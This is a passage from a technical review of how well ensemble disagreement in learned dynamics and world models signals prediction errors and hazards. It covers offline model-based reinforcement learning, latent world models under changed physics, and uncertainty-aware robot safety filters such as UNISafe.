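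The ensemble standard deviation had the highest rank correlation in every column, but the largest difference of means, which measures disagreement alone, did almost as well. On HalfCheetah, the correlation for all three of the better scores fell by about 0.2 in the replay test. A policy trained without a penalty moves towards states where the model is too optimistic, and these errors may be harder to detect than errors on another policy's log. Hopper showed no such drop, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

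A deterministic simulator has no noise to predict, so any variance the ensemble members predict there must come mostly from a poor fit, which is why predicted noise tracks the error. On a real robot, predicted noise would also rise with harmless sources of random variation, such as gravel, so these correlations may not carry over. Lu and colleagues note that offline model-based research had until then used only deterministic environments.

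### Large errors and distance from the data

The median error grew as rollouts got longer, but in individual rollouts the error spiked suddenly, and the model often returned to accurate predictions afterwards. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested the scores as detectors, counting the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of predictions as positive cases.

For the largest difference of means, the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.91 and then 0.93 as the positive cases narrowed from the worst 10% to the worst 5% and then the worst 1%. *Average precision*, roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient, fell from 0.54 to 0.40 and then 0.26. Random guessing would give 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, so average precision for the worst 1% was still about 26 times the chance level. But at a typical threshold, most alarms for the worst 1% would be false, despite the higher AUROC.

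The scores were worse at identifying steps far from the training data. The same score identified the 10% of steps furthest from any logged example with an AUROC of 0.77. Ensembles can be confident far from their training data. Lu and colleagues relate this to a known tendency of neural networks to map very different inputs to similar internal representations.

The members' confidence far from the logged data is sometimes justified. In one hopper rollout, the model predicted correctly at a point far from the data and made a large error at a point close to it, so an alarm based on distance would have been wrong both times. A score that tracks error is more useful to a planner than one that tracks distance, as long as the members' confidence far from the data is justified. At the terrace edge it is not, and a correlation averaged over thousands of hopper steps can't show how often such confidence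 is wrong.

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of ensemble members and found no best size. Adding members improved or reduced the correlation depending on the task, the log and the score. For MOPO's score, a larger ensemble could improve the rank correlation while weakening the linear correlation, because taking the maximum over more members changes the shape of the score's distribution.

### What rewards show about the scores

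The rewards that Yu and colleagues reported for MOPO in 2020 are less direct evidence, because they depend on more than how well a penalty tracks errors. The tests included two standard benchmarks, the jumping cheetah, and a four-legged "ant" that had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle from a log of running straight ahead.

| Task | Noise penalty | Disagreement penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
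| HalfCheetah, mixed log | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 |
| Two-legged walker, mixed log | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 |
| Cheetah jumping | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 |
| Ant running at an angle | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 |

We can't tell from the HalfCheetah log which penalty is better, because having no penalty worked just as well. The walker's results varied too much between runs to distinguish the two penalties. On each of the last two tasks, the noise penalty's lead is only about twice its standard error over six runs. On these tasks, though, having a penalty at all can matter a great deal when a policy has to leave its data. With the noise penalty, the ant also learned to run at 45 degrees, but it failed at 60 and 90.

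Although predicted noise had this lead, disagreement ranked errors at least as well in the tests by Lu and colleagues. Reward depends on the size of the penalty and how steeply it rises, as well as on how well it ranks errors. For a single state variable, the ensemble variance and standard deviation put all steps in the same order, because the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Yet when Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO's settings automatically, the variance brought large gains as a penalty on HalfCheetah but never performed well on the hopper.

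Across 12 benchmark logs, this automatic search chose the ensemble standard deviation or variance nine times, MOPO's predicted noise three times, and MOReL's pure disagreement score never. The chosen ensembles had 6 to 13 members. The tuned method scored 65 on average, against 34 for MOPO, but the search also changed the rollout length and the weight of the penalty.

### Stopping rollouts where the model is uncertain

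More recent methods use disagreement to decide how far to trust each rollout. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) presented MACURA, which builds on MBPO. MACURA ends a rollout when disagreement at an imagined step passes a threshold, whereas MBPO schedules rollout lengths in advance. The threshold adapts during training and is a multiple of the 95th percentile of first-step disagreement scores, averaged over all rounds so far.

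MACURA's score compares the members' whole predicted distributions in pairs. For one state variable, if two members predict the same variance σ² and their means differ by d, the score for the pair works out as

d² / (8σ²).

Disagreement therefore raises the score more when the members predict low variance. If two members' predictions for the loose bricks are 10 units apart, the score is 1,250 when each predicts a variance of 0.01 and 0.125 when each predicts a variance of 100. Members that model a skid as noise, by predicting high variance, would also suppress MACURA's warning about it, even if their mean predictions still differed.

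The theory behind MACURA bounds how much worse a policy can perform in reality than in the model. This bound accounts for rare errors because it depends on the largest model error anywhere in the trusted region, not the average. The algorithm can't measure that largest error, so it uses disagreement as a substitute, assuming that the networks have enough capacity to represent the true dynamics.

In a demonstration with a simulated pendulum, where the true dynamics are known, areas of low disagreement coincided with areas of low model error. On several standard tasks, MACURA learned faster than MBPO and often earned more reward. When the researchers replaced MACURA's disagreement score with one that compares each member with the rest, training on a simulated humanoid diverged. Fixed thresholds and very strict thresholds also made learning unstable. The very strict ones left the policy with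 too narrow a range of training data.

Infoprop, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a year later, tries to remove disagreement from the imagined states themselves. It merges the members' predictions into one Gaussian with mean μ̄ and variance σ̄², which is meant to represent only the real randomness. It then draws a state ŝ from a random member, as MBPO does, and draws the next state of the rollout from a Gaussian with

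mean = μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄), variance = (1 − K)σ̄², where K = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σ_Δ²).

Here σ_Δ² is the variance of the members' means, which measures their disagreement. If the members agree, K is 1 and the rollout continues from ŝ. The more they disagree, the closer the next state's mean moves to μ̄. On the wooden jetty, where ordinary sampling gives a total variance of 9, Infoprop would keep only the predicted noise variance of 1.

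Disagreement can still end the rollout. The variance (1 − K)σ̄² reflects how uncertain the true next state remains once ŝ is known, and Infoprop converts it into a measure of lost information. A rollout stops if the loss at one step exceeds the 99th percentile of losses on the training data, or if the total loss grows too large. The software applies these limits to each state variable separately. The hopper has 11 variables, so between about 1% and 11% of its training transitions would exceed at least one single-step limit.

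MACURA and Infoprop can rank the same two steps in opposite order. Suppose two of five ensemble members predict a 10-unit skid on the loose bricks and three predict none, all with a noise variance of 0.01. On the wet slope, the members predict a noise variance of 9, and the variance of their means is only 0.1. MACURA's score would be about 750 for the bricks and 0.003 for the slope. Infoprop's remaining variance would be 0.1 for the slope but only 0.01 for the bricks, because it can never exceed the predicted noise variance. The bricks might still exceed Infoprop's limit, depending on how many noisy steps the training data contain.

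Infoprop relies on the assumptions that, wherever the software uses the model, the model's bias is negligible and it doesn't underestimate the noise. At the terrace edge, the model is substantially biased but the ensemble members agree, so disagreement doesn't stop the rollout. Where these assumptions held, the method worked well. On the hopper, its imagined data stayed close to the real data in rollouts of up to 100 steps, while the data from MBPO and MACURA contained severe outliers. Learning was unstable on the humanoid, which the researchers attribute mainly to the policy's training, not to the quality of the imagined data.

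*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, a 2026 position paper from the same group (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues), still describes disagreement as a good indicator of model error only "assuming sufficient model capacity". It reports that a small one-wheeled robot learned to race with Infoprop after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. This is good evidence that the model was accurate enough to learn from on real hardware. It doesn't show that disagreement would flag a rare accident, and in *Nothing to Disagree About*, also from 2026, disagreement rose far less than error on unfamiliar actions.

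### Ten hazards among 10,000 transitions

Suppose 10,000 transitions include 10 hazards, and an alarm detects 8 of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate. It would also sound on about 500 of the 9,990 harmless transitions, so only 8 of about 508 alarms (1.6%) would be real. A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop about once every 20 transitions.

This imaginary detector is better than those Lu and colleagues tested. Its AUROC would be about 0.96 if the scores of hazardous and harmless steps followed bell curves of equal width, while the best scores in their test reached 0.93 on the worst 1% of errors. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.08%.

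Rank correlation would barely change if the detector missed all 10 hazards. If the hazards had the largest errors but were ranked lowest by disagreement, ρ would still be 0.994 as long as the rest of the ranking was perfect. Starting from a more realistic ρ of 0.79, moving them from the top to the bottom would also lower it by only about 0.006. Lu and colleagues prefer rank correlation partly because outliers hardly affect it. That makes sense for comparing penalties, but not for finding rare accidents, where the outliers matter most.

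Average prediction error has a similar weakness. Amad and van der Schaar prove that if none of the available models can represent a system exactly, the one with the lowest one-step loss will rank some set of policies wrongly for some reward. They also trained models both to predict the next state and to rank policies correctly. This more than halved the reward lost by choosing the wrong policy, while squared prediction error rose by 17%.

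Tests with few hazards also leave the detector's true detection rate highly uncertain. If the detector catches 8 out of 10 hazards, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Even if it catches all 10, it could be missing about a quarter of such hazards.

A test with no accidents is easy to overrate for the same reason. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which for large n is about

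p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 turns without a fall, the patrol robot's true fall rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or one fall every three or four days at 1,000 turns a day. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same, so 10,000 turns on a few dry nights provide little evidence about the fall rate on wet nights.

### Large errors and hazards are different things

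The tests by Lu and colleagues come closest to covering rare events in the worst 1% of errors, but these are large prediction errors, not accidents. A model can be badly wrong about how a cheetah's leg swings without any danger, while a 20 cm error in the robot's predicted position could send it over the terrace edge. Squared error is summed across all the state variables, so larger errors in other variables can hide a small error in the one that matters.

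Lu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and the MACURA and Infoprop papers don't separately report how well their scores detect hazardous transitions. Luo and Ma count safety violations, but these counts measure how a whole control system performs, not how accurate a warning is. Wang's test comes closer. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.60 for collisions, but the test didn't separate collisions the model failed to predict from those it predicted correctly.

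The replay method could fill this gap for simulated robots. Engineers could load many different states from just before an accident into the simulator and check how often disagreement passes the alarm threshold when the model predicts a safe outcome. They would need about 300 independent cases of this kind without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the alarm misses fewer than 1% of such cases.

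## Disagreement in image-based world models and under changed physics

The tests so far used state-based models, but many robots rely mainly on cameras. Even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Predicting every pixel of the next image would be slow, and most pixels don't affect what the robot does next. Dynamics models for images, usually called *world models*, therefore tend to compress each image into a *latent state*, a shorter list of numbers computed by a trained network. They then predict the next latent state. An ensemble's members disagree about latent states too, but a large disagreement there does not necessarily mean a large error in the robot's predicted position.

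### How a latent world model predicts

A common design, the *recurrent state space model* (RSSM), computes each latent state in two ways:

posterior: q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

prior: p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

Here z is the latent state, a the action and o the camera image. Only the posterior uses the new image. Training favours latent states from which the network can reconstruct the image and the reward, and it pulls the prior towards the posterior. While the robot is moving, each new image corrects the latent state. A rollout has no images, so the software applies the prior repeatedly.

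Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, added an ensemble to a model of this kind. Five small networks each take the current latent state and an action, and predict the encoding of the next image. Disagreement is the variance of their predictions. The prior still generates the rollout, and the five networks only score each step. Sekar and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching states with high disagreement. Across 20 simulated tasks, the agent used what it learned this way to nearly match one that had received the task rewards all along. Disagreement about latent states can therefore lead an agent to useful new experience, but this result doesn't show that it warns of errors.

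All five networks also read the same latent state, so none of them can respond to anything the encoder leaves out.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* tested whether disagreement tracks the error of long rollouts in an RSSM. The researchers used four simulated tasks: a pole swing-up, a running cheetah, a hopper and a walker. They trained models with five random seeds per task and gave each model five one-step predictors. They then generated 50-step rollouts and ran the same actions in the simulator. To compare the rollouts with the simulator's results, they trained an extra decoder that computes body positions from the latent state.

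For each trained model, the rollouts started from the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. In rollouts from the familiar, low-disagreement states, disagreement stayed low while the error in body positions grew. In rollouts from the unfamiliar, high-disagreement states, disagreement soon fell to the level of the familiar rollouts, but the error also grew. When the model received new images during the rollout, its predictions from unfamiliar states became more accurate instead.

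The researchers used disagreement to choose the unfamiliar states, so the high starting values are not evidence that disagreement detects such states. Some of the later fall is also expected, because scores chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme at the next step. The same effect should have raised disagreement in the rollouts from familiar states, but disagreement there stayed low while the error grew.

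The researchers attribute this to the prior pulling rollouts towards latent states that were common in training. Suppose the patrol robot's model starts a rollout on the unvisited jetty. After a few steps, the imagined state may look like ordinary paving, which the ensemble members agree about. A method that stops a rollout at its first uncertain step could still catch this one at the start, but it might miss a rollout that begins on familiar paving and gradually goes wrong.

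The evidence for the pull itself comes from two-dimensional plots of latent states for the best run on each task, and it is weaker than the evidence for the gap between error and disagreement. In a plot for a state-based ensemble trained on a similar cheetah, an unfamiliar rollout becomes unstable instead, with high disagreement. The researchers ask readers to treat this part as "observations rather than definitive findings".

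When imagined rollouts drift towards familiar states, they can also make a plan look better than it is. A trained agent spends most of its time doing the task well, so familiar states tend to earn high rewards. In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per model, the predicted rewards were systematically higher than the simulator's rewards for the same actions. The predictions were accurate when the model received a new image at each step. If a model imagined a stumble turning back into normal running, the planner would get a high reward and low disagreement, even though the real robot might have fallen.

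A driving experiment supports the same conclusion. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from an RSSM's latent state. Its AUROC was 0.85 on states that used the camera image and fell to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, so the rollout gradually lost information about the obstacle. Ensemble disagreement identified obstacles with an AUROC of only 0.52. This is weaker evidence against disagreement than it seems, because ensemble members should agree when the model is well informed about an obstacle. The experiment also used a single random seed.

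### Ranking errors in physical units

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a world model on DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a large collection of general images. They froze the encoder and trained only the predictor, which takes the latent states of recent frames and the actions. Its loss is the squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of the actual next image. To plan, the software encodes a picture of the goal, then uses the cross-entropy method to find actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to that encoding.

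This predictor outputs one latent state with no variance, so a noise penalty like MOPO's is not available. *Nothing to Disagree About* tested whether disagreement could be used instead on Push-T, a task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block around a simulated table. The researchers trained three predictors on resampled sets of episodes. They also trained a *probe*, a small network that estimates the block's position from a latent state, so that they could measure errors in pixels. The simulator's frame is 512 pixels wide, and the block is 120.

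For one-step predictions under the training conditions, disagreement ranked the physical errors fairly well (ρ = 0.56) and identified the worst quarter of errors at each step with an AUROC of 0.80. Part of this came from motion, since a moving block is harder to predict and the ensemble members also disagree more about it. With the amount of motion held fixed, ρ was still 0.41.

In imagined rollouts, ρ fell to 0.22 by step 15, and the AUROC fell from 0.77 at the first step to 0.62. Pooling all the steps would have hidden much of this decline, because error and disagreement both grow along a rollout. In the pooled data, the number of steps elapsed ranked errors as well as disagreement did, but it can't help a planner choose between two plans at the same step.

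In both studies, disagreement was a poor guide to errors far into a rollout, but it failed in different ways. In the RSSMs it fell back to normal, whereas in DINO-WM it rose roughly linearly for 50 steps and lost its ability to rank errors. The different encoders and training losses may be enough to explain this, but how disagreement was measured may also matter. In *Biased Dreams*, all five predictors start from the same imagined state at every step, so differences between them can't accumulate. The DINO-WM ensemble feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, so small differences may add up.

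The source of the test data matters at least as much as the length of the rollout. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors built on the same DINOv2 encoder, this time with a simulated cheetah. When the states and actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement ranked errors in the predicted features with a ρ of 0.678. With random behaviour, ρ was 0.027 (confidence interval −0.029 to 0.080). Vakalis also varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the trained policy's behaviour.

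Disagreement also ranked errors in two other families of world model, with a ρ of 0.776 in one and 0.417 in the other. Vakalis then added a measure of distance from the training data to the score. This helped slightly on the DINOv2 predictors, where Vakalis developed the rule, but lowered ρ to 0.756 and 0.388 in the other two families. A correction for unfamiliar inputs should therefore be tested separately on each kind of model.

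*Nothing to Disagree About* argues, in response to Vakalis's result, that a planner needs to know about physical errors rather than errors in latent features. In the paper's own tests, disagreement ranked latent errors far better than physical ones, so Vakalis's 0.678 may overstate how well disagreement would predict errors in the position of a robot or a block.

The most favourable evidence comes from Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained one large world model on video from 200 simulated tasks and computed three warning signals from it. One was the variance between repeated random samples of the next latent state, which resembles disagreement but needs no ensemble. Busy scenes inflated the raw signals, so they divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each adjusted signal correlated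 with rollout error at about 0.80.

Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors come mainly from sparse data, and show that collecting data where a signal was high improved the model on new tasks. The 0.80 result may partly reflect differences between easy and hard tasks, much as the pooled DINO-WM results partly reflected the step number. The held-out sequences also followed the same physics as the training data.

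### A slippery floor lowers disagreement

Worn tyres or a newly polished floor change the physics. *Nothing to Disagree About* studied such changes with 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but in one the physics changed halfway through. The ensemble members predicted one step ahead from the three latest real frames. A fully imagined rollout could not have tested their response, because the change would never have reached their inputs.

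The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout. "Observed error" is the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the actual frame.

| Change | Physical error | Observed error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor: the block slides on after a push | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
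| Sudden 80-pixel shove, at the step where it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| New lighting, same physics | none | – | 1.13 |

The slippery floor nearly tripled the physical error, yet disagreement fell by about a quarter. The lighting change raised disagreement the most, although it had no effect on the block. Disagreement was 1.00 at the moment of the shove, as expected, because nothing could have predicted the shove. Two steps later, when the displaced block was clearly visible in the input frames, disagreement had dropped to 0.74.

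With the alarm threshold set to flag 5% of unchanged rollouts, disagreement flagged 2% of those on the slippery floor and 3% of those after the shove. Suppose a patrol robot had an alarm with the same rates, and the floor was slippery on 1% of nights. After an alarm, the chance that the floor was slippery would be

(0.01 × 0.02) / (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.4%.

An alarm would be evidence that the floor was not slippery. A safety filter that vetoed actions when disagreement was high would therefore intervene less often on the nights when the robot needed it because the floor was slippery.

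Differences in motion do not explain the drop in disagreement on the slippery floor. The block moved almost twice as far per step there, and more motion normally goes with more disagreement. When the researchers sorted the steps into five groups by how far the block had moved, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in every group. In a separate test of several constant friction levels, most of the drop disappeared under the same check, so they stopped counting that test as evidence.

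The ensemble had only three members, each trained for about 5% of the steps used for the published DINO-WM model, and their errors on held-out data were more than twice as large as that model's. Better members would probably disagree less overall, which would change the alarm rates. Better training alone seems less likely to reverse a comparison between paired rollouts, but nobody has tested this. The probe was also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels when the block error was 7.9. Correcting for this raised the effect of the slippery floor on physical error from 2.79 to 3.04.

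The study covers a single task, and its simulator is deterministic, so it gives no information about noisy environments or about ensemble members that predict a variance. None of the changes caused an accident. A sliding block is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for a skidding robot.

### What the members ignored

Three frames are enough to show how a block is moving, so the members could in principle have detected the slippery floor. To test whether the members used this information, the researchers kept the current frame and the actions but replaced the two earlier frames. The replacements were either copies of the current frame, which removed all signs of motion, or frames from another rollout, which gave the members a history that didn't fit the scene.

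Removing the motion made almost no difference, even on the slippery floor, where the block typically moved 46 pixels across the three frames. The members' latent error rose by 2 to 3%, and the published model's fell by 2.5%. Using frames from another rollout raised the error by 6 to 65%, depending on the model and the floor. The predictors therefore used the earlier frames, but hardly at all to infer the block's motion. Disagreement also rose more with frames from another rollout (24 to 28%) than without motion (5%).

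A small classifier given the same three encoded frames could tell the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77, so the encoder was not the main obstacle there. The classifier may, however, have used differences in the block's path rather than the sliding itself. When the friction between pusher and block changed, the classifier reached only 0.60 from encoded frames but 0.88 from raw pixels, so the encoder had discarded much of the evidence before any ensemble member could use it.

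The predictors could fit the training data without using the block's motion. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame, and the friction never varied. Ignoring motion may also explain why disagreement fell on the slippery floor instead of staying flat. Once the block has slid away from the pusher, a single frame shows an untouched block, and untouched blocks stayed still in training. Ensemble members that ignore motion would all confidently predict that the block stays still.

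Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, found a similar dependence on training in a simulation where a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A model that received touch readings but was not trained to predict them kept no usable trace of stiffness in its latent state. When the model was also trained to predict touch, a probe could recover about half of the variation in stiffness. A model may still leave information in its latent state unused or use it wrongly. A probe could read drag almost perfectly from one model's latent state, yet that model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

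The Push-T study concludes that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, because members that all ignore the block's motion have no basis for disagreeing about it. It does not test this, and members with different encoders might at least recover some of the friction evidence that DINOv2 discards.

### Why changed physics can escape the signal

After training, each ensemble member is a fixed function, so the same state and action always produce the same predictions and the same disagreement, even if the floor has changed since. This is true of both state-based ensembles, such as PETS, and image-based ones.

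Statisticians distinguish two ways the world can depart from the training data. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change, for example because the robot visits a new place or the lighting differs. In *concept shift*, the inputs look the same but lead to different outcomes. Disagreement depends only on the inputs, so it can respond directly to covariate shift, but it can respond to concept shift only if the new physics also leads to inputs on which the members' predictions diverge.

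Suppose the patrol robot always brakes from the same speed at the same spot, and in its log it always stops within 10 cm. One night the floor is freshly polished, and the robot will slide 60 cm. When it brakes, the models' inputs are the same as on every other night, so they all predict a stop within 10 cm, with the same tiny disagreement. Disagreement could rise during the slide if the robot had never moved at that speed so close to the wall. Disagreement might not rise at all in the middle of a large hall, where the log covers every position at every ordinary speed.

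Ensemble members can use a history of recent states to infer that the floor has changed, but the Push-T experiment showed that they may not learn to do so. Training on floors with different friction would make that history useful for prediction. The researchers expect such training to fix the friction problem but leave the same weakness for any other property that stays constant in training, such as the robot's load or the wear on its gripper.

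Comparing each prediction with what then happens avoids this weakness. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) used this comparison to detect doubled gravity in a simulated walker, and *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to detect motors that no longer carried out commands correctly. The method can raise an alarm only after a prediction has failed, so it helps the patrol robot only if the first slide does not end in the fountain.

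## Safety systems that act on disagreement

A warning prevents an accident only if the robot responds to it usefully. Several research groups have built ensemble disagreement into a robot's control system and counted the accidents that followed. The results depend heavily on whether the training data contained the hazard.

### Early tests with collisions and lava

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained small drones and a model car to avoid obstacles using camera images. Their ensemble does not predict the next state. Each member takes an image and a planned series of commands and outputs a number f, which the logistic function L converts into a probability of collision. The planner uses a more cautious estimate,

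L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

and multiplies it by the square of the speed, so possible fast collisions cost the most. If f averages −4, the ordinary estimate is about 2%. With a standard deviation of 3 and λ = 1, the cautious estimate is 27%, which encourages the planner to slow down.

The robot is meant to have its first collisions at low speed and learn from them, so the training data includes the hazard by design. In the car experiment, the cautious version had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than a version that ignored uncertainty, but each version had only two training runs, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. A more informative control experiment, on a simulated drone, replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Small constants did not make training safer, and a constant large enough to make it safer severely hurt the drone's performance.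 Disagreement therefore did more than slow the drone down everywhere.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents could avoid a familiar danger in a new layout. The ensembles were made up of policies and of networks that estimate future reward, not dynamics models. In a small grid with one square of lava, averaging nine networks led to fewer deaths than using one. In CoinRun, a platform game with lava pits, combining five agents made no significant difference.

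Kenton and colleagues then used the spread of the five reward estimates as an alarm on 1,000 new CoinRun levels. For agents trained on only ten levels, the spread improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less in predicting falls up to ten steps ahead. The hazardous transition is the jump, which happens a few steps before the fall. The alarm therefore worked best after that transition, when the agent was already in mid-air and couldn't avoid the lava.

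### How UNISafe turns disagreement into a filter

A *safety filter* checks each action that a robot's policy or human operator proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes UNISafe, a filter for robots that use cameras. The first step is to train a world model on recorded runs, along with a classifier that gives each latent state a safety margin, negative for failures. The second is to train a separate probabilistic ensemble to predict the next latent state.

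UNISafe measures disagreement with the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*:

u = H(average of the members' distributions) − average of H(each member's distribution).

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the members predict the same distribution, u is zero, however noisy that distribution is. For two members that predict the same variance σ² for one variable, with means a distance d apart, the formula becomes

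u = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−d² / 4σ²)).

If the members' predictions for the loose bricks are 10 units apart, u is 0.69 when σ² is 0.01 but only 0.12 when σ² is 100. As with MACURA, the warning is weaker when the members model a skid as noise.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that uses held-out data to set limits with a guaranteed error rate. For each held-out run, the software finds a level that only a small, chosen fraction of the run's scores exceed. It then sets the threshold high enough to cover most of those levels. With 99 runs and a permitted error rate of 5%, it would use the 95th smallest level. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold on nearly all its steps. This limits false alarms in runs from that source, but not missed hazards, because the calculation uses no examples of hazards.

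UNISafe treats an imagined step as a failure if the classifier recognises a known failure or if u exceeds the threshold. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates a value V for each latent state. V is roughly the lowest safety margin the robot would reach from that state if it acted as safely as possible. The same process trains a fallback policy to maximise this margin. During operation, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V for that state is above a small positive limit, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Because V accounts for later states, the filter can turn the robot back before it reaches the uncertain region.

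The score has to apply to the transition as well as the predicted state. In one example, a world model predicted that a car would drive into an obstacle missing from the model's data, then reappear somewhere safe. A check of the final predicted state would have found nothing unusual, much as disagreement fell back to normal in the rollouts of *Biased Dreams*.

### What UNISafe prevented

The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. None of the 1,000 training runs entered the area that counted as a failure. UNISafe still identified 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states identified to 43%.

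This is an unvisited region, like the wooden jetty, and the result shows that disagreement can keep a robot out of such a region. But the dangerous area was also unfamiliar, so the test can't show whether the robot recognised danger or only avoided the unknown.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The training data contained 3,000 runs, including failures. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, a similar filter that checks only for known failures, and with versions of UNISafe that used other uncertainty scores. They tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

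| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe: known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted noise | 25% | 64% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe with variance of members' means | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

The filter for known failures accounts for about half of the drop from 41% to 20%, and adding disagreement accounts for the rest. With 1,000 trials per filter, the drop from adding disagreement is too large to explain by chance. Seo and colleagues attribute it to LatentSafe overestimating the safety of unfamiliar actions. Toppled blocks were already in the data, so disagreement helped by restricting the arm to actions whose results the model could predict.

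They call the variance of the members' means "total uncertainty", but in the PETS variance split it is the epistemic part. It differs from their own score mainly in that it doesn't shrink when the members predict more noise. Using it led to 20 fewer failures per 1,000 trials, which could be chance, and 180 fewer successes. An engineer might accept that trade for a robot working beside people, but probably not for one that stacks blocks.

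The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without making it collapse. The training data included 90 collapses, which cover only some of the ways a tower can fall. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, UNISafe allowed fewer collapses than LatentSafe. They assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation, and they warn that predictions can be wrong even in situations like those in the training data.

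### A slippery zone with no warning

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe without that assumption. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, with collisions labelled as failures. They then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The training data therefore included collisions but no examples of the faster motion that led to them in this zone.

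In their example run, UNISafe's score barely changed when the car entered the slippery zone, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The researchers also mapped the score over positions and headings. It was low throughout, with no noticeable difference between inside and outside the zone. The slippery floor in the Push-T experiment did not raise disagreement either.

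A second adaptive filter, ACoFi, also failed to prevent the collision. It checks whether its estimates of V are consistent from one step to the next. Those estimates came from training inside the same world model, so they could remain consistent while the model was wrong about the car's speed.

### Widening the margin after an error

Cao and Bansal propose using the prediction error itself. At each step, the software compares the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image:

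eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖.

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set the radius q of a ball around the next predicted state, then searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value V. If that value is too low, the fallback policy takes over. The ball shrinks when predictions are accurate, so the filter rarely interferes, and grows after large errors, so the fallback takes over more readily. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

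The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts a target miss rate αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and a lower αₜ produces a larger radius. Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without one raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. A cap on the radius, set from calibration runs, keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing real. The radius starts at this cap because the filter has no recent errors to use yet.

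The coverage guarantee concerns prediction errors, not accidents. Over T steps, the share of misses is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ),

with probability at least 1 − α_cal, where α_traj and α_cal are the tolerances used to set the cap. In the robot-arm simulation described below, these were 0.1 and 0.05. For a run of 100 steps, the bound works out as 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 0.47. The guarantee therefore allows the error to exceed the radius on nearly half the steps, and any of those steps could be the hazardous one. The cap also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs, which changed physics may prevent. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and offers no formal safety guarantee.

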